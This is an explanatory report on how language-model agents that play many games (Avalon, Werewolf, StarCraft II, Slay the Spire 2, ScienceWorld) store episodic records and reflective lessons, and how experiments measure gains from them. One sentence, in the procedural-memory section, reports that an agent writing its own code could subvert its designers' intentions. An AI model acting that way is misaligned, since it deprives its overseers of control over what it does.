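# Episodic and reflective memory in language-model agents that play many games, and consistency between games

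## What a language-model agent keeps when a game ends

A language-model agent is a program that plays a game, or does some other multi-step task, by querying a large language model at each step. The model, which is the same kind of system that drives chatbots, takes in text called a prompt and produces a likely continuation. Ordinary code describes the situation to the model in words, extracts a legal move from the reply and carries it out. Researchers have run such agents in chess, poker, Minecraft, StarCraft II and bluffing games, and some want to know whether an agent plays better, or at least more consistently, after many games.

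A language model by itself keeps nothing from a game. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) call language models "stateless", meaning that no information passes from one call of the model to the next. Each move is therefore shaped by the prompt and the model's weights. The weights are billions of numbers set by training before the first game, and play does not change them, although developers can use a separate method to retrain a model on its own games.

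### One turn after another

*A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes play as a closed loop. The game produces an observation, code turns it into text, the model proposes an action, and the action changes the game, which produces the next observation. On the tenth turn, the model can access the first nine only through whatever text about them the code has put into the prompt.

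A record of recent events alone may not be enough to keep an agent's play consistent. Hu and colleagues describe PokéLLMon, an agent for Pokémon battles. Facing a strong opponent, it switched Pokémon turn after turn and never attacked. Its designers largely fixed this by adding the agent's reasoning from the previous turn to the next prompt.

The prompt also has a maximum length, called the context window. One method extends it past two million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). But even when the material fits, Du (2026) notes in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that models recall the middle of a long prompt less reliably than either end, and that the computation required for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length.

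Designers can append everything that has happened so far to the prompt, or they can rebuild the prompt each time. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Its agent plays Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which the player assembles a deck while fighting up through floors of monsters, and makes a median of 67 strategic model calls per game. For each call, the code writes a new prompt from five slots: fixed instructions, the format of the legal moves, relevant rules, summaries of earlier games, and tactical guides. It does not append a transcript of earlier calls. This keeps the prompt short however long the game runs, but anything the code has not saved is lost by the next decision.

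When a game ends, the code discards the last prompt, and the model's weights have not changed. The agent therefore starts a second game in the same state as the first, unless someone has set it up to save information between games.

### The running example: Avalon

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) uses a five-player version of The Resistance: Avalon, a party game of hidden loyalties, to study reputation among agents with memory. Each player secretly receives a role. Merlin and two loyal servants are good, while the Assassin and a minion are evil. The evil players know each other. Merlin also knows who they are but has to hide this knowledge. The two servants know only their own role.

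The game then runs for up to five missions. A leader proposes a team of two or three, the players discuss it and vote, and the team goes on the mission if a majority approves. Each member secretly plays success or fail. Good players must play success, but evil players may play either. A single fail makes the mission fail without revealing who played it, so an evil player who lets the first mission succeed looks just like a good one. Evil wins if three missions fail. If three succeed, the Assassin gets one guess at Merlin's identity, and good wins only if that guess is wrong.

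Ellawela's players, Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve, all run on GPT-5.1. They keep their names from game to game, but the code reassigns their roles at random, so Bob can be the Assassin in one game and Merlin in the next. At the end of each game, every player learns all the roles.

### Memory inside a game and memory between games

On mission three, Alice uses memory within the game to recall who was on the team that failed mission two. To recall in the next game that Bob argued hard to get himself onto teams when he was evil, she needs memory between games, which requires a different mechanism.

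*A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zhang, Bo and colleagues, 2024) formally distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of memory. It uses "trial" for one complete run and "step" for each exchange within it. Memory in the narrow sense draws only on the current trial, and the agent empties it when the trial ends. Memory in the broad sense adds earlier trials, including trials at other tasks, and outside knowledge such as a manual. Carried-over memory, the subject here, is anything stored in one game that can reach the model in a later one. A rulebook that the designer supplies does not count, since no game produced it. Of the 28 systems in the survey's table of memory sources, only six drew on earlier trials.

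A good score does not show that an agent uses such memory. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, distinguish two sources of competence: reasoning within a single game and experience accumulated over many. In their Othello example, a beginner likes the move that flips the most discs, while an experienced player has often learned that such moves give the opponent good squares. A strong model might avoid the greedy move in its first game by thinking a few moves ahead, without having learned anything from play.

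### Four kinds of memory, and where reflection fits

Agent researchers took their names for kinds of memory from psychology, partly through older AI programs such as Soar, which stored current circumstances, facts, past events and rules of action separately. Sumers and colleagues applied this scheme to language models in 2023, and researchers still use it. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps all four kinds and adds sensory memory, a brief buffer for raw images and sound that matters little in games played through text.

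*Working memory* holds what the agent needs for its present decision, such as the mission under way, who accused whom, and its own plan. Du equates it with the context window. Sumers and colleagues define it more broadly as a data structure that persists across model calls and from which the code selects what goes into each prompt.

*Episodic memory* stores what happened on particular occasions, such as "Game 3: Bob was the Assassin, played success on mission one and fail on mission two."

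*Semantic memory* holds knowledge that is not tied to a particular event, such as the rules of Avalon or the observation that evil players often let the first mission pass.

*Procedural memory* is knowing how to do things. It is implicit in the model's weights and explicit in the agent's code. Voyager, a Minecraft agent, saves each successful routine as a runnable program and retrieves it by its description. Such a store is called a skill library. In some agents, including that of Cheng and colleagues, the entries are instead tactical advice in prose, retrieved when a certain type of situation arises. Sumers and colleagues consider writing to procedural memory much riskier than writing to the other stores, because new code can easily introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

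This scheme has no separate category for reflective memory, which consists of statements the agent writes about its past play, such as the cause of a loss or advice for next time. *Generative Agents* (2023), an experiment with 25 simulated townspeople, brought the idea to a wide audience. It introduced reflection as a second type of memory, more abstract than raw observation. Researchers have disagreed about the label ever since. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built an agent that writes a critique of a failed attempt and receives it on the next one. They call the store of critiques an "episodic memory buffer", while Sumers and colleagues classify the same critiques as semantic memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) resolves this by dividing reflection into stages, in which the agent takes episodic records as input, reasons about them in working memory,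 and stores the result in semantic memory.

Most lessons an agent keeps from a game are general, but some are less general than they look. Sumers and colleagues illustrate Reflexion's semantic knowledge with the sentence "there is no dishwasher in kitchen". This is true of one kitchen, but another house may well have a dishwasher.

A more useful distinction is between report and interpretation. "Bob was evil in game 3" is episodic, and anyone can check it against the game log. "I trusted Bob because he played safe early, so next time I should wait until mission three" is reflective. It combines a theory about why the game went wrong with a prediction that the theory will hold again, and the log is not enough to settle either. A single stored note can contain both report and interpretation.

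Many papers also use "episode" to mean what this report calls a game. *Agents in the Large* (2026) uses "episodic task" to mean a task with a bounded goal, without referring to a type of memory.

### Notation and the no-memory baseline

Let M(k) stand for the memory store, the place outside the model where records and lessons sit, as it is when game k begins. M(1) is usually empty. After game k the agent updates the store:

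M(k+1) = U( M(k), H(k), r(k) )

Here H(k) is the record of game k, r(k) is its result, and U is the update. During game k, at step t, the agent chooses its action:

a(t) = π( s(t), h(t), R( M(k), s(t) ) )

Here s(t) is the situation, h(t) is the history of the current game so far, π is the model with its fixed weights, and R is retrieval, which selects the stored items that go into the prompt for this decision. Du writes much the same pair of equations but updates the store after every step, whereas the equations above update it only when the game ends.

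The update can be crude or elaborate. Reflexion adds one new critique and drops the oldest, usually keeping no more than three, and retrieval returns them all. *Competence-Aware AI Agents with Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (2024) describes a variant in which the model merges old critiques into summaries as they pile up. Du thinks a good update also removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes entries.

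In the second equation, only M(k) brings anything from an earlier game. The no-memory baseline is the same agent playing the same games with the store empty at the start of each one. A claim that an agent learned from experience needs this comparison, since results can improve without any memory. Shinn and colleagues gave a baseline agent repeated attempts at the same household tasks, without reflections, and counted how many it had solved so far. The count still rose until somewhere between the sixth and seventh attempt, because the agent solved some tasks just by trying again.

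Comparing an agent with a no-store baseline also has limits. In Slay the Spire 2, the agent of Cheng and colleagues won 3 of 10 games with no store and 6 of 10 with a skill library. They call the difference directional, because a gap that size could easily arise by chance in so few games (p ≈ 0.37). People had also written one of the libraries that reached six wins, so even a statistically reliable gap would show only that the store's contents helped, not that the agent had learned them by playing.

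When an agent keeps memories between games, the games are no longer independent samples, because a loss in game 2 can change how it plays game 9. A sequence of twenty games is therefore a single sample of how the agent learns. Measuring how reliably it learns requires running the whole sequence several times, each time from an empty memory store.

### Five meanings of "multiple games"

A paper that reports learning over multiple games may mean any of five things, and they ask very different amounts of a lesson.

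A lesson from one game is easiest to reuse when the next game starts from the same position. Shinn and colleagues used this setup with ALFWorld, a set of text-based household chores such as finding a spatula in a drawer. After a failure, they reset the same environment and let the agent retry. The spatula is in the same drawer each time, so the lesson can name that drawer. In a game with no chance and a predictable opponent, only the model's own replies vary between attempts, so a list of the winning moves would be enough.

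That list is useless when chance events change between games. In Slay the Spire 2 the card draws, rewards, enemies and map paths differ each time, and Cheng and colleagues chose the game partly because no agent can replay a fixed route through it. A lesson for such a game has to describe a type of situation. Some designers require this in the instructions for writing lessons. The prompt in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls for experience that is "generally useful rather than only applicable for the current map". In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), a study of robot agents, the instructions include a warning that coordinates measured in one scene are not commands for another. Researchers can test whether lessons carry over by using held-out seeds, which are random starting conditions the agent did not meet while building its memory. *AlphaDefect*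 (2026) cites a result in which DemoEvolve, a system that uses human demonstrations to improve the code around the model, raised the average floor reached on held-out seeds from 18.17 to 28.83.

In Avalon, the same players can play several games, with roles redrawn each time. Knowing that Bob is evil is very useful to Alice in game 3 but worthless in game 4. Knowing that Bob goes quiet when he is evil may remain useful, because it ties a habit to a role. But unlike a deck of cards, Bob also has a memory, and if Alice says her theory aloud, he can start talking more when he is evil.

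Lessons are harder to reuse when the rules stay the same but the best strategy changes. Slay the Spire 2 has eleven difficulty levels, and the higher ones add cumulative modifiers that, according to Cheng and colleagues, shift strategic priorities. Their agent files its summaries of past games by difficulty level, among other things, which should make it less likely that advice from an easy game appears in a hard one without a label. In Avalon, the number of players can change the best strategy. With five players, one saboteur can make any mission fail. With seven or more, the fourth mission fails only if two players sabotage it, so an evil player who has learned that one fail card is enough will waste the card and may expose themselves.

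The last case is a different game. Guo and colleagues chose Four in a Row, a small Othello, and CircleCat, in which the player walls in a cat before it escapes, because each has an obvious move that attracts beginners but is often weak. These moves are, respectively, extending the visible line, flipping the most discs, and blocking the cell next to the cat. A lesson carried from one of these games to another could not mention lines, discs or walls. "Distrust the move with the biggest immediate gain" would apply to all three, but it would give almost no guidance on which move to play instead, and it would do harm in a game where taking an early gain is correct.

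## Episodic memory: records of particular games

The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed the distinction between episodic and semantic memory in 1972. Episodic memory includes particular events, such as losing a chess game in the school library last Tuesday. Semantic memory includes general knowledge, such as the fact that bishops move diagonally, which people usually know without being able to say when or where they learned it. Tulving originally defined episodic memory by the information it stores, namely dated events and the relations of time and place among them. He also held that the two kinds of memory overlap and constantly interact.

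Tulving recounts in *Episodic Memory* (2002) that psychologists first defined episodic memory by materials and tasks, and later by ideas such as self, subjective time and autonoetic consciousness, which is roughly the awareness of an event as part of one's own past. Wheeler, Stuss and Tulving call personal "mental time travel" the hallmark of retrieval from episodic memory.

Only the earlier definition applies to game-playing agents. Code can store what happened, when, where and to whom, and a researcher can check all four without deciding whether a language model experiences anything when it reads the record. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well agents recall their own games, uses Tulving's distinction only as a guide to what to measure. *Position* (2025), which argues for giving agents episodic memory, likewise defines such memory by characteristics that would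 be useful to an agent.

In Avalon, an episodic record gives the event, the time and the people involved. Place matters little in Avalon, but in StarCraft or Minecraft the record would also give a position on the map. In all three, a record counts as episodic in practice if someone could check it against the log of a particular game.

### Hard cases

If the code pastes the whole transcript of game 3 into the first prompt of game 4, that transcript is episodic memory, because every line describes a particular moment. Retrieval returns all of it, without selection.

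A table with one row per game, giving the roles and the result, would be episodic. A table showing only that Bob's side has won seven of ten games would not be, because a reader can't recover any individual game from it.

The summary "In game 3, Bob played one success and one fail" passes the test because it describes a particular game, but it omits the order of events, which Tulving's first definition included. Order matters in Avalon because a success followed by a fail fits an evil player who builds trust and then exploits it. A reader of this summary cannot tell whether Bob did that.

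Records written by another agent are harder to classify. In Tulving's account, episodic memory belongs to the person who lived through the event. But a model playing game 4 can access game 3 only through stored text, whether from Alice's store or Charlie's, and in Ellawela's experiment the same model plays both. The records differ in the information they contain. Alice's includes what she saw and thought at the time, including her secret role. It seems reasonable to call Charlie's record episodic but second-hand, and to distinguish it from Alice's when someone claims that an agent learned from its own play.

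Some evidence suggests that the difference affects performance. Li and colleagues asked agents about games they had just played and about games played by another model, GPT-4.1. A model with the whole log in its prompt did better on GPT-4.1's games, while agents with a separate memory system tended to do relatively better on their own games. The games differed between the two conditions, though, so who played them may not explain the whole gap.

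### Recording, indexing and retrieval

The designer first has to choose what one record contains. *Generative Agents* stores each observation as a sentence, along with the time the agent made it and the time the code last retrieved it. *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each conversation into short dated summaries, called gists, and facts of the form "who did what to whom", with dates where possible. It also converts relative dates into absolute ones. In Avalon, this would mean storing "Bob was evil in game 3" instead of "Bob was evil last game", which becomes false or misleading after one more game.

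Shu and colleagues also keep facts that appear to contradict each other. This suits a game in which roles change, because "Bob is evil" can be true of one game and "Bob is good" of another. Du's advice that a good update should resolve contradictions should be applied carefully here, because an update that kept only the newer statement would erase the record of the earlier game.

Indexing gives each record a key that the code can use to find it. The most common key is an embedding, a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the angle between them, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Code can also index records by game number, player, role or board state.

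Retrieval then decides which records reach the prompt. In *Generative Agents*, summarizing everything a townsperson named Isabella had experienced led her to give a bland answer about what she was passionate about. Selecting relevant memories produced a more specific answer, about planning events such as a Valentine's Day party. The selection uses this score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

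Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the code last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the memory is created. The prompt offers brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the present situation. Before adding the three numbers, the code rescales each one across the stored memories, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

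scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The formula allows a different weight for each part, but the designers set all the weights to 1.

Here is an invented example. Alice plays one game of Avalon a day and is now in game 10. Bob went on a successful first mission and wants to join the second. Alice's prompt has room for one old game, and the store holds three that the code has not retrieved since writing them:

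- Game 2, eight days ago: good completed three missions, but Bob, as the Assassin, named Merlin and won.
- Game 5, five days ago: Bob was evil, played success on mission one and sabotaged mission two.
- Game 9, yesterday: good won easily.

The importance ratings and similarities below are also invented. Each cell shows the raw value followed by the scaled one.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
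|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 2 | 0.38 → 0.00 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.55 → 0.17 | 1.17 |
| Game 5 | 0.55 → 0.33 | 6 → 0.60 | 0.80 → 1.00 | **1.93** |
| Game 9 | 0.89 → 1.00 | 3 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

Game 5 gets the place, which is the sensible choice. But retrieving a memory also resets its recency, which makes it more likely to be retrieved again. Suppose that a moment later Alice considers whether the Assassin will find Merlin, and the scaled relevance is now 1 for game 2, 0.5 for game 5 and 0 for game 9. Game 2 scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.0. Game 5, now the most recent, scores 1 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.1 and is chosen again, although game 2 matches the question better. Without the earlier retrieval, game 5 would have scored only 1.43.

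Rescaling also stretches small differences, so similarities of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 would spread across the whole range from 0 to 1. The importance rating comes too early for some events, such as Bob's success card on mission one, which looks mundane until mission two fails.

*Generative Agents* aimed to simulate believable townspeople rather than strong players, and ran its agents on GPT-3.5. The agents' most common errors included failing to retrieve the relevant memory and adding invented details to memories they did have. Each agent stores its reflections with its observations, and both share the limited space in the prompt.

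### The Werewolf experience pool

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, built an early system that carried episodic records between games. Their agents ran on GPT-3.5 and played seven-player Werewolf. In this game, two werewolves secretly eliminate a player each night, and the surviving players debate and vote out a suspect each day. The werewolves play against two villagers, a seer who can check one player's role each night, a guard who can protect one player each night, and a witch who has one healing potion and one poison.

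After each game, the code adds records from all seven players to an experience pool. Each record has three parts:

- *Reflection*: the agent's summary of the situation at that point. Despite the name, it is not a lesson about past play.
- *Response*: what the agent said next.
- *Score*: 1,000 minus the length of the game in days for a winner, or the length in days for a loser.

If a game ends on day 4, every statement by a winner scores 996 and every statement by a loser scores 4. This favors quick wins and slow losses. It also gives a winner's worst blunder the same score as their best move.

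In a later game, the agent summarizes its current situation, and the code retrieves up to 50 stored reflections whose cosine similarity to that summary exceeds 0.85. Early trials suggested that using the whole retrieved set could make play worse, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the crude scoring. They therefore pass on only the response with the lowest score, as a probable bad example, and several with scores near the median, as probable good ones. A language model compares these responses and writes a suggestion for the prompt.

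The median is an odd choice for this score. Winners' scores are all near 1,000 and losers' are all near zero, so the median falls among the winners only if most of the retrieved records came from winners. The suggestions could also be very general. For example, one quoted in the paper advises the agent to "vote to kill someone based on your observation and analysis", which the rules more or less require already.

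The researchers tested whether more games helped by building pools from 10, 20, 30 and 40 games. They gave suggestions only to the villagers' side and played 50 games in each condition. Pools of 10 and 20 games noticeably raised the villagers' win rate and made games last longer, which the researchers count as a sign of stronger resistance. The 30-game pool also made games last longer but hardly changed the win rate. The 40-game pool raised the win rate slightly but made games shorter. The researchers found no clear trend in win rate as the pool grew.

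Fifty games is too few to rule out a modest trend, because the 95 percent margin of error for a win rate near 50 percent is about 14 percentage points either way. The opponents' play also changed during the comparison. The werewolves used a fixed model and had no pool, but the amount of deception they used varied with the size of the villagers' pool, presumably because they were reacting to different play.

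*WereWolf-Plus* (Xia, Song and colleagues, 2025) reused the idea only for votes. Its code stores each player's summary of the debate before a vote, finds past summaries with a similarity above 0.5, and picks those with the highest scores. This brings back the assumption that winners' records are good, which Xu and colleagues had tried to avoid.

The results were mixed. In 12-player games, Xia and colleagues gave the pool to a good side running on the model Doubao. Against werewolves running on DeepSeek-V3, the good side's voting success rose from 0.37 to 0.42. Against GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 0.91 to 0.65, and accuracy at identifying roles fell from 0.89 to 0.66. In eight-player games, voting success rose in five of six comparisons and fell from 0.13 to zero in the other. Xia and colleagues conclude that the pool works, but they ran only ten games in each setting, and the large drop against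 GPT-4o-mini is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. Stored records have also failed to help outside Werewolf, as when Cheng and colleagues saw no benefit from summaries of past runs at the lowest difficulty of Slay the Spire 2.

### Replaying stored moments in StarCraft II

EpicStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, often repeats the stored action, whereas Werewolf agents read old records as advice. Wu and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, wanted to stop its model from drifting between plans over a game with thousands of steps. Each record contains a time in the game, the state at that time and the action taken. The store holds 4,592 records from five victories.

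At each step, the code finds the records with the current game time. It compares their states with the current state by counting how many items and how many values differ, rescales the two counts, weights them equally, and keeps the three closest matches. The agent then takes the action from the best match without calling the language model.

The model's smaller role is to propose new actions at intervals, based on the current state and a few recent ones. These proposals wait in a queue, and the code uses one when the retrieved record contains no action. The model's prompt also describes the strategy behind the retrieved moments, so that its proposals fit the plan already under way.

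Wu and Hu compared EpicStar with Chain of Summarization, an earlier agent that summarizes recent events in the current game. The opponents were StarCraft's built-in players at levels 5 and 6 of 10.

| Opponent | Model | Chain of Summarization | EpicStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Level 5 | GPT-4 Turbo | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| Level 6 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.3% | 15.0% |

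With GPT-4o-mini, EpicStar won 67.5 percent of games at level 5 and 30 percent at level 6. It used about 75,000 tokens a game, compared with 518,000 for the older agent, probably because it rarely calls the model.

The win rates are less conclusive. EpicStar played 40 games in most conditions but only 20 with GPT-4 Turbo, and the results for the older agent come from its original paper, not a new run. Wu and Hu also did not test EpicStar without its episodic memory, reasoning that it would then work much like Chain of Summarization, so there is no true no-memory baseline.

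They did test the opposite case, in which the agent relied on retrieved records without the model's new proposals. This version won 60 percent of games at level 5, matching the best result for Chain of Summarization. At level 6 it won 17.5 percent, against 30 percent for the full agent. So the stored moves account for much of the agent's skill at the easier level, while the model's own proposals seem to matter more against a harder opponent.

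A hand-written, rule-based program, not EpicStar, made those stored moves in the five winning games, against opponents at levels 6 and 7. The experiment is good evidence that a few well-chosen records can guide play, even on maps where none of the recorded games took place. But it does not show an agent improving through its own experience. Wu and Hu also leave open what happens as the store grows, or when its records contradict each other.

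### How well agents recall their own games

EMemBench directly tests whether an agent can remember what happened in a game, which is hard to infer from win rates. After an agent plays a game, a program uses the game's internal state to generate about 80 questions with known answers, and the agent must answer them from whatever memory it has. Li and colleagues used 15 text adventures and Crafter, a survival game played from images.

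They compared models that had the whole log in the prompt with models that used one of three memory systems (Mem0, LangMem or A-MEM), which store selected information outside the prompt and retrieve it later. The table gives GPT-5.1's percentage of correct answers in text games.

| Skill tested | Whole log | Mem0 | LangMem | A-MEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling one fact | 76.7 | 43.4 | 42.7 | 51.4 |
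| Linking several facts | 35.7 | 8.7 | 33.0 | 34.6 |
| Finding a pattern (induction) | 30.7 | 23.0 | 34.2 | 21.0 |
| Location and direction | 34.5 | 13.5 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| Order and timing | 54.1 | 53.5 | 70.1 | 62.7 |
| Logic and causes | 57.6 | 18.4 | 23.5 | 63.2 |
| Rejecting false premises | 46.9 | 92.1 | 87.9 | 73.5 |
| **Overall** | 49.7 | 36.3 | 48.8 | 49.9 |

The overall scores for the whole log and A-MEM are almost identical, but with A-MEM the model was much worse at recalling a single fact and much better at rejecting questions about things that never happened. Part of the second advantage may not reflect better memory, since an agent that finds nothing in its memory can get these questions right by saying that they have no answer.

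Memory systems helped weaker models more. A-MEM raised Qwen2.5-32B from 40.8 to 51.4 percent in text games, and Qwen3-32B from 44.9 to 51.9 percent, the best overall score in those games. The best overall score in Crafter was only 43.8 percent, from GPT-5.1 with the log in its prompt. Scores were low on induction, where no system exceeded 34.2 percent in text games or 20.2 percent in Crafter, and on location and direction in Crafter, where the best score was 24.3 percent. Newer models might do better.

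Induction questions ask, for example, for the longest unbroken run of moves in one direction, so missing a single relevant step can make the answer wrong. When the researchers read the wrong answers, they found that some agents missed the key moment and declared the question unanswerable, some undercounted, and some mistook attempts for successes. One agent counted every attempt to chop wood when the question was about wood collected. An agent that makes this mistake could record a failed plan as a successful one.

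Eleven people took a version of the text-game test for comparison. They answered 23.2 percent of questions correctly from memory and 65.6 percent with the log, or 71.6 percent when they had three minutes per question instead of one. The agents are therefore more accurate on this kind of detail than people working from memory, but less accurate than people who can consult the log.

The results on timing were less clear. On LoCoMo, a test about long conversations, memory systems improved Qwen models' answers to questions about time by 17 to 35 points. In the text games, the same systems lowered Qwen3-32B's score on timing by 7 to 14 points. Li and colleagues suggest that condensed memories blur the order of individual steps. That is plausible, but GPT-5.1 did better on timing with LangMem and A-MEM, so condensing a record does not always have this effect.

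EMemBench tests an agent's memory only of the game it has just finished. Questions across many games are likely to be harder. "What happened on mission two of game 3?" can be answered from one record, but "Has Bob ever sabotaged the first mission when he was evil?" requires the records of every game in which Bob was evil. A search for similar text can easily miss some of these, because their descriptions may look nothing like that of the current game.

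REMem is designed to handle questions of this second type. Shu and colleagues distinguish recollection, which reconstructs an event and its circumstances, from reasoning across several events. Their system links gists and facts in a graph that the model can search repeatedly, filtering by date or following links between events.

The tests of this system used GPT-4.1-mini and covered conversations and reading passages, not games. On Test of Time, which asks about the order and duration of events, the system answered 93.1 percent of questions exactly right with repeated searches and 72.5 percent with only one. A model with all the text in its prompt scored 79.7 percent. Repeated searching did not improve simple recollection on LoCoMo, where the system scored 77.5 percent with one search and 76.2 percent with repeated searches. This is probably because most questions there can be answered from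 a single conversation.

Removing the gists lowered the LoCoMo score of the repeated-search version from 76.2 to 48.9 percent, while removing the separate facts lowered it by only about two points. This is a reason for a game agent to keep a readable account of each event and not just a list of who did what.

Dates remained a problem. In a sample of 100 errors on another test of reasoning about time, 42 percent came from finding the right people or organizations but matching them to the wrong period, and another 18 percent from mistakes such as confusing "before" with "after". The Avalon equivalent of the first kind of error would be remembering that Bob was the Assassin but placing that in the wrong game.

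## Reflective memory: lessons an agent writes about its own play

An agent that stores only episodic records has to work out what it can learn from its old games again during each new game. Reflective memory stores these conclusions as the agent's own statements about its past play. A lesson is a statement of this kind that is meant to guide later decisions.

Lessons are easy to confuse with an agent's thoughts during a game and with facts about the rules. Before each action, many agents write down a thought about the present position, such as "Bob has said little, so I will keep him off this team." The code discards that thought with the rest of the prompt when the game ends. A reflection looks back on play whose outcome the agent already knows, at least in part. A fact about the rules, such as that a single fail card makes a mission fail, is true however the agent plays, while a lesson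 depends on how this agent tends to play. For example, a warning against trusting anyone after mission one is useful only to an agent that sometimes does so.

### One lost game, three texts

Suppose that Alice is a loyal servant in game 7 and evil wins. Her memory store could then hold three different texts about the loss (the game is invented):

- *Record*: "Game 7. I was a servant. Bob and I went on mission one, which succeeded. Bob, Charlie and I went on mission two, which failed with one fail card. I blamed Charlie and argued for putting Bob on mission three. Missions three and four also failed. Bob was the Assassin and Eve was the minion."
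- *Diagnosis*: "We lost because I took Bob's success on mission one as proof that he was good."
- *Lesson*: "As a servant, do not clear anyone on the strength of one successful mission."

The diagnosis implies that the good side would have done better if Alice had doubted Bob, but the log contains no game in which she did. Perhaps Alice's error made little difference because Diana, who was Merlin and knew about Bob, hinted so faintly that nobody noticed. The lesson can be good advice even if the diagnosis is wrong, and a correct diagnosis can lead to bad advice such as "never put Bob on a team", which is useless once the code reassigns the roles.

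Designers do not always ask for the three texts separately. After each game, Ellawela's agents write a short assessment of what they did well and what they could improve, and a brief observation about every other player's style. In *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation* (2023), an earlier Avalon experiment, the agents write three recommendations for playing a role and then work them into their existing strategy for that role.

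### Reflexion

Shinn and colleagues turned reflection into a simple loop in 2023. One component, the actor, attempts a task. An evaluator scores the attempt. It can be a language model, a hand-written rule or a comparison with the right answer. If the attempt fails, a model reads the attempt, the score and any earlier critiques, and writes a new critique for the actor's next attempt. In the notation used earlier:

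c(k) = Reflect( H(k), r(k), M(k) )

Here c(k) is the new critique, which is added to the few already in the store. The result r(k) may be only "pass" or "fail", so the critique has to supply the rest, including which action was wrong and what to do instead.

ALFWorld signals when a household task succeeds but not when it fails. Shinn and colleagues therefore had the agent stop and reflect if it repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or if it took more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks, 22 percentage points more than an agent that restarted without reflecting. The agent without reflections often failed because it acted as if it were carrying an object it had never picked up.

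Another of their experiments compares the two kinds of memory. The agent answered questions about supplied passages and retried the ones it got wrong. One version used episodic memory, with its most recent attempt included in the prompt. Adding a written critique raised accuracy by a further 8 points. This is some evidence that a record of a failure is more useful with an explanation, though the task was reading comprehension and the agent was retrying the same question.

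The method did not help on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must find and buy a requested product. The researchers stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving and its critiques were unhelpful. Reflection also did not help StarChat-beta, a small model, which solved 26 percent of a set of programming problems with or without it.

Reflexion assumes that the agent can retry the same task and has a reliable signal of success. Neither is true in Avalon, because Alice can't replay game 7 with the same hidden roles, and a win does not show that she played well. The headline figure also counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. An agent that plays each game once needs lessons that improve its first attempt at a new game, and this experiment did not measure that improvement.

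### Conclusions drawn from many records

A Reflexion critique mostly concerns one failed attempt. The reflections in *Generative Agents* draw on many records, and no failure has to prompt them. The code adds up the importance ratings of recent events and starts a reflection when the total passes 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day. It then works as follows:

1. The model reads the agent's 100 latest records and proposes three questions that they could answer.
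2. For each question, the code retrieves relevant memories, using the retrieval score described earlier.
3. The model writes five insights from these memories and cites the numbered records that support each one.
4. The code stores the insights with pointers to the cited records.

Later reflections can cite earlier ones, so the insights form a tree with observations at the bottom and increasingly abstract statements above them.

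The researchers illustrate the benefit with Klaus, a student who has to choose someone to spend an hour with. Using only observations, the agent chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbor it often passed but hardly knew. With reflections, it chose Maria, because it had concluded that Klaus and Maria both cared about research.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 100 people rank agents' interview answers by believability, then converted the rankings into a rating. The full system scored 29.89 and a version without reflections scored 26.88. The difference was statistically reliable, but it concerned believability, and an agent can give a believable account of Klaus without making better decisions. Du describes a much larger effect, writing that without reflection the agents' behavior broke down within 48 simulated hours. The original experiment could not have shown this, because all versions answered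 questions from memories that the full system had accumulated, and the researchers chose not to rerun the town without reflection.

In Avalon this procedure could produce a statement such as "Bob goes quiet when he is evil (because of games 3, 5 and 9)." The citations make it easy to check that Bob was evil and quiet in those games, but they leave out any game in which he was quiet and good. Du recommends making agents cite evidence for their reflections but warns that the cited cases may be unrepresentative.

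### Lessons from success as well as failure

An agent that reflects only on failures may never record why its good moves worked. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) argue in *Positive Experience Reflection for Agents in Interactive Text Environments* that such an agent can start well and then get stuck at its first error. Their method, Sweet&Sour, also has the agent reflect each time it completes a subgoal, explaining what worked and what might apply elsewhere.

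The code puts these reflections in a short-term store, so the agent can use them at its next step without waiting for another attempt. Reflections on failed attempts go straight into a long-term store. Lippmann and colleagues write in the main text that the code moves the short-term reflections to the long-term store when an attempt fails, but their published algorithm deletes them. This difference determines whether a game agent can learn from good play in a game it lost.

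They tested the method in ScienceWorld, a text game of school science tasks, such as boiling water or finding out whether a fork conducts electricity. The game awards points for each subgoal, up to a total of 100. The last two columns show Sweet&Sour with one type of reflection removed.

| Model | No reflection | Reflexion | Sweet&Sour | Failures only | Successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 21.7 | 32.5 | 24.6 | 25.8 |
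| Mistral Large 2 | 24.8 | 27.6 | 44.6 | 31.1 | 32.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.0 | 45.3 | 54.6 | 44.9 | 42.3 |

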